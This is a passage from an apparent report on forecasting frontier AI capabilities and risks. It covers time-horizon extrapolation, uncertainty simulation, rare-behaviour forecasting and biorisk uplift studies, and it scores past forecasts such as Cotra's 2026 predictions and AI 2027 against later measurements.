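4.7 × log₂(40/2) = 4.7 × 4.32 = 20 months

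With 50 million tokens, the horizon was about 14 hours, so the forecast becomes

4.7 × log₂(40/14) = 4.7 × 1.51 = 7 months

Both forecasts describe the same frontier, and the 13 months between them come entirely from the token budget. Both could be right, because they concern different measurements. The government therefore has to include a token budget in its threshold. If a likely attacker could afford 50 million tokens, the second forecast is the relevant one.

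Using one doubling time for both budgets is a simplification. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives AISI's more recent doubling times as 67 to 91 days with the small budget and 40 to 50 days with the large one. At those rates, the forecasts shrink to 10 to 13 months with the small budget and 2 to 2.5 months with the large one. The shortest forecast should worry a government most, but it's also the least reliable, because it starts from a 14-hour horizon that is itself an extrapolation. The longest task in AISI's suite of short exercises would take an expert 12 hours. The government would need a test with much longer tasks to tell whether a model had reached 40 hours.

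The formula also gives the date when the trend line crosses the threshold, but the first model to cross will probably be above the line. In the invented series in the previous section, models typically scatter around the line by 0.32 doublings, and a model that far above it would cross about a month and a half before that date.

### How wide the range should be

A single date hides three kinds of uncertainty. The starting level may be wrong, the rate may be wrong, and the trend may not last. An evaluator can combine them by simulation:

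1. Draw a starting level at random from its plausible range.
2. Draw a doubling time from its plausible range.
3. Decide at random, with stated probabilities, whether the trend continues, speeds up or slows down, and adjust the doubling time.
4. Calculate the time to the threshold.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 80% of the results.

The next table does this for the 20-month forecast. It uses an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 4.2 and 5.3 months, and an 80% chance that the true starting level is between 1 and 4 hours. It also uses a 50% chance that the trend continues, a 25% chance that progress immediately becomes twice as fast, and a 25% chance that progress slows to AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months. These probabilities are judgements chosen for illustration.

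| Uncertainty included | 80% range for the crossing | Chance of crossing within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate only | 18 to 23 months | Close to zero |
| Rate and starting level | 15 to 26 months | About 2% |
| Rate, starting level and possible change of trend | 10 to 36 months | About 21% |

The first row accounts only for error in the fitted slope. From it, the government would conclude that it had at least a year and a half. The last row gives a one in five chance that the government has less than a year, which could justify starting on safeguards now. The central estimate is 20 months in every row, so a reader who sees only that number would miss the difference.

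METR's range for a one-month horizon covers only some of the uncertainty in the forecast. METR calculated it from 10,000 random variations of the data and methods, such as resampling the tasks and models. METR acknowledges that the range leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which cause most of METR's uncertainty.

Even the range in the last row may be too narrow, because it treats errors in the starting level and the rate as independent. If the newest model's score is too high, it raises both the starting level and the rate, and both errors make the forecast date earlier. Refitting the whole line to resampled data accounts for this correlation.

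A forecast can depend heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend. Lyptus Research puts the hacking horizon at about three hours. It would reach 40 hours in 37 months at the rate since 2019 (doubling every 9.8 months), or in 21 months at the rate since 2024 (doubling every 5.7 months). A confidence interval around either trend line doesn't account for the uncertainty about which starting date to use.

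### Whether the trend will last

The main argument for extrapolation is that it has worked before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that it worked reasonably well for Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). AI scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to build it, have also held while that computing power grew by several orders of magnitude. The review adds that forecasters can compare separate trends, such as compute, benchmark scores and time horizons, and trust them more when they agree. Since 2019, a forecaster who expected METR's time horizons to grow exponentially would have done much better than one who kept expecting the growth to stop.

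Growth continued, but its rate changed. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about four, which roughly halves the time to any threshold. The record therefore supports a forecast of continued rapid growth better than it supports a particular date. According to the review, extrapolation also assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Compute is the most likely cause of a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that horizons have grown exponentially because compute has. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If both horizons and compute have grown at steady rates, it follows that

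future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, the doubling time doubles. In the illustration, it would go from 4.7 to 9.4 months, and the 20-month forecast would become 41 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They considered the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability would arrive seven years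 later than the simple trend suggests.

The delay is small for thresholds that models reach before the slowdown begins. A 7-month forecast made at the end of 2026 would hardly change, and a 20-month forecast would end about when the slowdown starts. Compute limits are therefore a much stronger reason to distrust a straight-line forecast to 2033 than one to next summer.

The theory also fits recent history poorly. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, notes that horizons used to grow about as fast as compute, at three to four times a year, but then grew about tenfold a year without a matching rise in compute growth. It attributes the change to a new training method, reinforcement learning, which had started with a small share of companies' compute and was then given far more. The post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once that share could no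 longer grow quickly. On this view, a new method speeds up the trend for a while, and forecasters have to estimate when the gains will run out. Epoch AI cautioned that the gains may also be confined to some fields.

AI could also change the rate by doing AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this by assuming that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave evidence that it was already happening. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. That range would shorten the 20 months in the illustration to between 7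 and 16. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

These arguments apply over different periods, so they don't cancel out. Over one or two doublings, a recent trend is probably the best guide available. Over four or more, a forecaster needs an explicit probability that the rate will change. Past changes give a rough starting estimate. METR's series had one clear change of pace in about seven years, in 2024. If such changes come at random at that frequency, the chance of at least one in the next 20 months is about 20%. Automated research is a good reason to raise that estimate, and the 50% in the illustration is defensible.

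### Prediction through a general index

A new test has too few results to show a trend. The forecaster can instead predict models' general ability, for which there is far more data, and use that to estimate their scores on the new test. Suppose the best current model is one unit of ability below the difficulty of a set of hacking exercises. It should score 27% under the logistic formula for capability indexes. If general ability rises by one unit a year, next year's best model should score 50%, and the following year's 73%.

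In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for the weighted averages of those scores that best captured the differences between models. One average, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents.

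That prediction took GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks as given. Forecasting the performance of models that don't exist yet requires predicting those scores too. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to do this. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, then either predicts a benchmark score directly or first predicts a general measure and converts it into a score. The general measure is either an average like Ruan's or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

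They backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, split them into four groups, and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
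| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the average of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that used release date together with a general measure were the most accurate. An error of 8 to 10 points is small enough to distinguish a score of 30% from one of 60%, but too large to tell whether a model predicted to score 55% will score above a 50% threshold.

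Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three tests of agents, using release date and Arena ratings because those were available for nearly all leading models. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public scaffolds. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the figures were 55% and 66%. The 33-point gap on SWE-Bench is several times the typical error in the backtest, so a forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold is of little use.

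The dates were far less certain than the scores. With good elicitation, the central forecast for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The central forecast for matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, was also December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The intervals extend further after the central date than before it because progress at half the estimated rate would double the wait, while progress at twice the rate would only halve it.

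The backtest is weaker evidence for these forecasts than it appears. Its six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, while the forecasts concerned agents that use tools. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, but the forecasts reached almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that most of their data predated reasoning models, so their forecasts might be too low.

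A dangerous skill may also change separately from general ability, as exploitation did in GLM-5.3. The index will then predict the wrong score for that skill.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Studies of how much a model helps people are too slow to repeat for every release. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating the result for a new model from its benchmark scores. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, so a value of 2 means that the model doubles it. The proposed formula is

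U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n

Past uplift studies would supply the values of U needed to estimate the weights β. A developer would then need a new human trial only as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level.

Nobody has backtested this proposal, and doing so would be hard because there are few comparable measurements. Vaccaro and colleagues' own review of published studies lists nine evaluations, only five of which report an uplift ratio. Those five report nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, for different tasks. The closest thing to a series is Anthropic's virus reconstruction task, on which uplift was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Three points are too few to test a trend line fitted to them.

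The ratios are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the model an uplift of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, while its report on the next generation gave the same model 1.5. That difference is as large as the differences between models that the formula is supposed to predict.

Adding more benchmarks as predictors wouldn't help much. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that most benchmarks measure largely the same thing, and when predictors rise together, a regression can't separate their effects. With so little data, an evaluator should use one or two predictors chosen in advance, such as a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluator should also predict the success rates with and without the model separately, because their ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model.

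### Rare behaviors at large scale

The methods above predict how later models will score. An evaluator who has tested the current model on a few hundred questions may also need to predict what it will do once it has millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this from a small sample.

Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability of each test query, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test might still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. To measure this probability, they either used the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words or sampled many answers. They then looked at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

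Suppose that the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
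| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 2.56 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.05 | 0.9% |

Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into the score −log(−log p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the most extreme values follow a common pattern even when the ordinary values don't.

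They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across a wider set of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Yet the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

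The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, but popular models handle billions of queries a day. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers. Attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, so for deliberate misuse the forecast is closer to a lower bound. The method is most useful for comparing versions of a model or deciding how much more testing to do. Evaluators need a new forecast whenever the model or its safeguards change.

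### Expert judgement

Some quantities, such as the chance that a trend will change, have no past measurements to extrapolate from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even developers often find it hard to predict how models will acquire new capabilities. People can still estimate probabilities, and a few rules make their estimates more useful.

The organiser should give everyone the same checkable question and the same data. Each person should then submit a probability and reasons before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the others' initial estimates. The group then discusses the reasons, and each person privately revises their estimate. The organiser combines the final estimates using a rule chosen beforehand, because choosing the rule after seeing them would let the organiser pick the result. Suppose three people put the chance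 of crossing a capability threshold within a year at 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 30%, the median is 20%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 26%. The organiser should also publish the individual estimates, because they show how much the forecasters disagree.

Experts in hacking or biology have different skills from experienced forecasters. A security specialist can judge whether a 40-hour horizon would be enough to attack a hospital network, but may have little practice at putting probabilities on dates. Asking people for the inputs to a forecast often works better than asking them for the final date. For example, an evaluator can ask them to estimate the chance that progress doubles in speed, then enter that estimate into the simulation above. Readers can then see how much the forecast date depends on it.

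AI models can produce such estimates cheaply, but they need the same scrutiny. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models on scientific advances from after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from multiple choices 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen at all, the models were right between 43.5% and 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Newer models may do better, and these questions were not about AI capabilities. But every forecaster should be compared with a simple baseline like this one. For a capability series, that baseline is the straight line, and an expert panel that cannot beat it over several rounds adds cost without improving the forecast.

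## Checking forecasts against what was measured

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some model will pass 60% of a set of hacking exercises by June. If a model does, the forecast was better than one of 50% and worse than one of 90%, rather than simply right or wrong. Scoring rules measure how much better or worse, and scores from many forecasts help show whether a forecaster or formula deserves trust.

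### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common rule in 1950, for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

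The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but it punishes misplaced confidence more heavily:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, which are fairly close, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. A forecaster who gave it no chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The logarithmic score suits forecasts of dangerous capabilities because it penalizes such underestimates more heavily, and a government that hears "1%" may make no preparations.

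A score means little without a baseline, since some questions are easier than others. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by predicting that next year's best model will beat this year's. The next table scores five invented forecasts against baseline probabilities calculated by extending last year's trend.

| Event | Did it happen? | Forecaster | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 60% |
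| 2 | Yes | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | No | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | No | 40% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Average logarithmic score | | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The forecaster narrowly beat the baseline on both scoring rules. If the fourth event had not happened, the baseline would have had the better Brier score, 0.22 to the forecaster's 0.25.

### Scoring ranges

Many capability forecasts are ranges. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of their 80% ranges will contain the result. Counting hits isn't enough, though, because a range from one minute to one year will nearly always contain a time horizon but is too wide to be useful. The interval score penalizes width as well as misses. For an 80% range, it is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it.

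For time horizons, it makes sense to measure both the width of a range and the size of any miss in doublings. A range of 10 to 40 hours is two doublings wide, and a range of 5 to 160 hours is five. If the measured horizon is 20 hours, the ranges score 2 and 5, and the narrow one does better because lower scores are better. If it is 80 hours, the narrow range misses by one doubling, which raises its score to 12, so the wide range does better with 5.

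One result isn't enough to establish whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time, but an overconfident forecaster whose 80% ranges contain it only 60% of the time will also usually have a range that contains the result. Telling the two apart with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 36 independent forecasts, or nine years at one a quarter.

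Results from the same source are not independent, so the real number is higher. An error in METR's tasks, for example, could make dozens of forecasts look right or wrong together. Evaluators can build a record faster by making short-term forecasts on several unrelated tests.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Ten were about particular tasks, five that AI would probably be able to do and five that it probably wouldn't, each with about 80% confidence. Cotra therefore expected to get about eight right. That score would be encouraging, but someone who was right only 60% of the time would do at least that well about one time in six.

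Another forecast was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile 15 hours and the 80th percentile about 40 hours. The record at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at nearly five hours. Extending the trend for a year from five hours gives very different answers depending on the doubling time:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
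|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra rounded the long-term trend to two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, then raised the forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up.

The forecast soon looked too low. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In early March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the horizon would probably be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A smooth curve through the three January percentiles would have given a horizon that long less than a 1% chance. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

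Taken at face value, the January forecast was excellent. The result was about a fifth of a doubling above the median, whereas the extrapolations to 16 and 43 hours each missed by about 0.7 doublings. The March guess was too high by nearly two doublings. But these figures come from different tests:

| Figure | Hours | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, as known in January | 4.8 | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| Opus 4.5, measured again | 5.3 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
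| January forecast | 15, 24 and 40 | Based on Time Horizon 1.0, but allowing for new tasks |
| Opus 4.6 in February | 12 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| March guess | Over 100 | Software tasks like those in METR's suite, if measurable |
| Best public models in November | Up to 27 | An extended suite with much longer tasks |

### How the resolution rule changes the verdict

METR's November report came almost exactly a year after the release of Opus 4.5. In that time the horizon grew from 5.3 to 27 hours, doubling every 5.1 months, but METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. At METR's estimated rate, the horizon would have reached about 54 hours by November starting from Opus 4.5, or about 75 hours starting from Opus 4.6.

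The most likely explanation is that the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, so older models would score lower on them too. The best models might then have a horizon of 54 to 75 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, if that suite had enough long tasks. This conversion is rough because it assumes the 3.6-month rate held all year and would have appeared on the old tasks. Results for the same models on both suites would give a better conversion.

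| Resolution rule | Result | January forecast | March guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's highest estimate on any suite | 27 hours | Just above the median | Too high by nearly two doublings |
| Time Horizon 1.1 only | No reliable figure above 16 hours | Undecided | Undecided |
| November's result converted to Time Horizon 1.1 | Roughly 54 to 75 hours | Too low | Too high by less than one doubling |

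The first rule best suits Cotra's January forecast, which was for the longest horizon reported. Cotra acknowledged then that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. The third rule better suits the March guess, which concerned tasks like those in the existing suite. By those rules, the January forecast was good and the March guess was somewhat high. The March guess can't be given a Brier or logarithmic score because it didn't include a probability.

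Cotra's 80th percentile also complicates the second rule. Cotra described it as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately in practice, though "probably around 40 hours" in reality. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 are unreliable. Someone could therefore argue that the result belongs in the top fifth of the forecast, even though 16 hours is close to the bottom of the forecast.

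A rule should also specify whose figure counts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a news report that models could finish tasks of "about a work week". A reader who took that as 40 hours would put the result at the 80th percentile instead of just above the median. The 27-hour figure is also inexact. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 possible, which would allow anything from 12 to 62 hours. Using METR's published central estimate avoids an argument about the true value, but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

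A different set of tasks could change the answer much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that need few new ideas and are easy to check. It forecast a 90% horizon of hours or days on the same tasks. These forecasts don't contradict Cotra's, because they concern different quantities.

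The January forecast also remains open until 31 December. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model and doesn't measure every release, so a strong model that comes out in December may not count.

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to judge. The best model scored 154 in January and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so a simple baseline would predict 169 or 170. Cotra forecast 169. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and newer models had overtaken it by the time Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. The forecast is close, but this shows only that the baseline worked. The index has also gained benchmarks since January, so anyone scoring the forecast should check whether the old models' scores have changed.

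### Forecasts about biology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about AI and epidemics for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute also asked when models would reach certain capabilities, such as matching a top-performing team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecasters expected that to take years, but a model had already done it.

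SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions chosen to suit their own expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio dated the first model to outscore the individual virologists to February 2024. The forecasters were therefore partly wrong about what models could already do when they made their forecasts. Testing existing models first would have prevented that error and cost less than surveying 68 people.

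A later exercise produced the opposite error. A non-profit called Active Site ran the laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier. Before the results came in, the institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices, with and without AI, would complete three core tasks used in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the predictions with the results. (Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.)

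| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 people, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to 5 of 76 people in the internet group and 4 of 77 in the AI group, so chance could have affected them a lot. The 95% interval for the internet group runs from about 2% to 15%, so the overall median forecast of 12% was consistent with the trial. The interval for the AI group runs from about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. Most forecasters expected too much from the models, or from novices using them.

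Superforecasters did best and virologists worst. This supports asking experienced forecasters as well as specialists, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and every group was tested on only one trial. A group that expects novices to do badly will look skilled whenever they do.

Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much those models would help in a laboratory. An evaluator who raised all biological forecasts because of the virology score would have made the laboratory forecast even less accurate.

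### Forecasts that ran too fast

Forecasters have often expected too much progress as well as too little. In December 2024, Cotra made forecasts for the coming year in a survey run by a group called Sage. The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk categories, and one each on AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after the forecast, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from about 2% to 24%.

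Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecast. Cotra predicted about $17 billion, up from Sage's starting figure of $4.5 billion, and the result was $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low. A friend of Cotra's put it at $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given about $24 billion. If the friend's figure is right, using it would have removed about half of the error without changing the forecasting method.

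Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there were serious arguments early in 2025 for very fast progress on programming tasks. If they were right, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, but without any very large jumps.

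Progress was also slower at first than in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the comments under *tdko's Shortform* (2025), readers compared the scenario's charts with GPT-5's results. One curve put the 80% time horizon at about four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. One reader also noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75%.

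By November 2026 people were reaching opposite verdicts on the same scenario. Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed and 114 times as long as Google's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, found that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, since a company might gain a lot from agents that do short tasks well. A scenario makes many predictions, and unless somebody lists them all beforehand, its critics and defenders can each choose the ones that suit them.

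Lifland and colleagues, who are part of the project, were grading a later forecast of their own. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures for Anthropic implied at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Outsiders could see the size of this miss because the project had published the whole distribution. But the implied speed-up was an estimate with a wide range, so the real miss could be smaller.

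The AI Futures Project had already revised its forecasts in the spring. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was the new AI models, and another was the switch to a new test, Time Horizon 1.1. Only the first is evidence that AI had done better than expected. To separate the two effects, the project could have run its old forecasting model on the new test's figures for the old AI models.

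Other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress or look likely to. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that slowdown, though the forecast period has another year left.

The Google DeepMind forecasts that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 are harder to compare with these. They predicted when models would reach certain results on particular tests of dangerous capabilities, so scoring them requires results from later models on the same tasks under a similar protocol. A high score on a newer hacking test wouldn't show whether they were right. An evaluator who publishes such a forecast should therefore budget for keeping the old test running until the forecast resolves.

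No single correction would have fixed all these errors. Adding a year to every date would have helped readers of *AI 2027* in 2025 but hurt them in 2026. Forecasters may give too much weight to the latest news. Expectations rose after o3 and proved too high in 2025, and Cotra's March guess followed one surprising model. But the sample is small, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed badly than roughly right ones.

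### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of harm are much harder to check. In the institute's first study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached capabilities such as the virology result. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

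People also respond to warnings. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a serious attack and a developer then strengthens its safeguards, a year without an attack doesn't show that the forecast was too high. A forecaster can try to avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for example on no new safeguards, but if the developer adds safeguards, the forecast can't be scored. If the condition is met, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can directly check the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

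Researchers can compare conditional forecasts with forecasts made after the condition is met. A model had already passed the virology test when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, yet the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, well below the first study's conditional estimate of 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, so the estimates don't contradict each other. But the gap suggests that 1.5% was not a stable estimate of what informed people would think once a model had passed the test.

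Participants in the second survey responded sensibly to the trial's results. Of the 65 who took part again after learning them, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their accuracy is weak evidence for the lower figures, since predicting what novices do in a laboratory is only part of predicting an epidemic.

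The best approach is to divide a risk forecast into steps and check the ones that produce results. A forecaster might reach 0.3% by multiplying three probabilities:

| Step | Probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can guide a novice through the laboratory work | 50% | Laboratory trials |
| Someone gets past the safeguards and makes a serious attempt | 20% | Tests of safeguards and reports of incidents |
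| The attempt causes a large epidemic | 3% | No direct check |

If a trial finds that models still don't help novices, the first probability should fall, and so should the final figure. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They said that if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the epidemic risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

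Developers can also forecast how well their safeguards will work. A developer could predict how many hours expert testers will need to get past its filters, or what share of a fixed set of dangerous requests the filters will stop. New measurements are available several times a year, so developers can find errors in their forecasts while there is time to act on them.

Minor incidents are more common than disasters, so forecasters can learn more from them. If a forecaster expects 20 confirmed cases of AI-assisted intrusion in a year and the cases are independent, the count should fall between 15 and 25 about four times in five. A count of 35 would show that the forecast was too low or that people had started reporting more. New incident reporting laws in California and New York make an increase in reporting plausible, so the forecast should state where the count comes from and what qualifies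 as a case.

The same approach works for predictions about very powerful AI. Anthropic has predicted that it could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of that at about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished Anthropic had added intermediate predictions. Readers could then have started checking Anthropic's reasoning well before the final date.

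### Revising a method after a miss

Before changing a forecasting method because a forecast missed, an evaluator should check that the measurement was correct. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake and reduced the estimate to 12 hours. A forecaster who had rebuilt a model to fit the first estimate would have been fitting it partly to that mistake.

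The next step is to find out which part of the forecast failed. Cotra did this in March and named two causes. The January calculation left out a month of progress because it counted from the start of the year, although the five-hour model came out in late November. It also relied on seven years of data, when the most recent year would have been a better guide. These findings are useful because each leads to a specific change. For example, counting from the model's release date raises the 16-hour extrapolation to about 19 hours and the 43-hour one to about 53.

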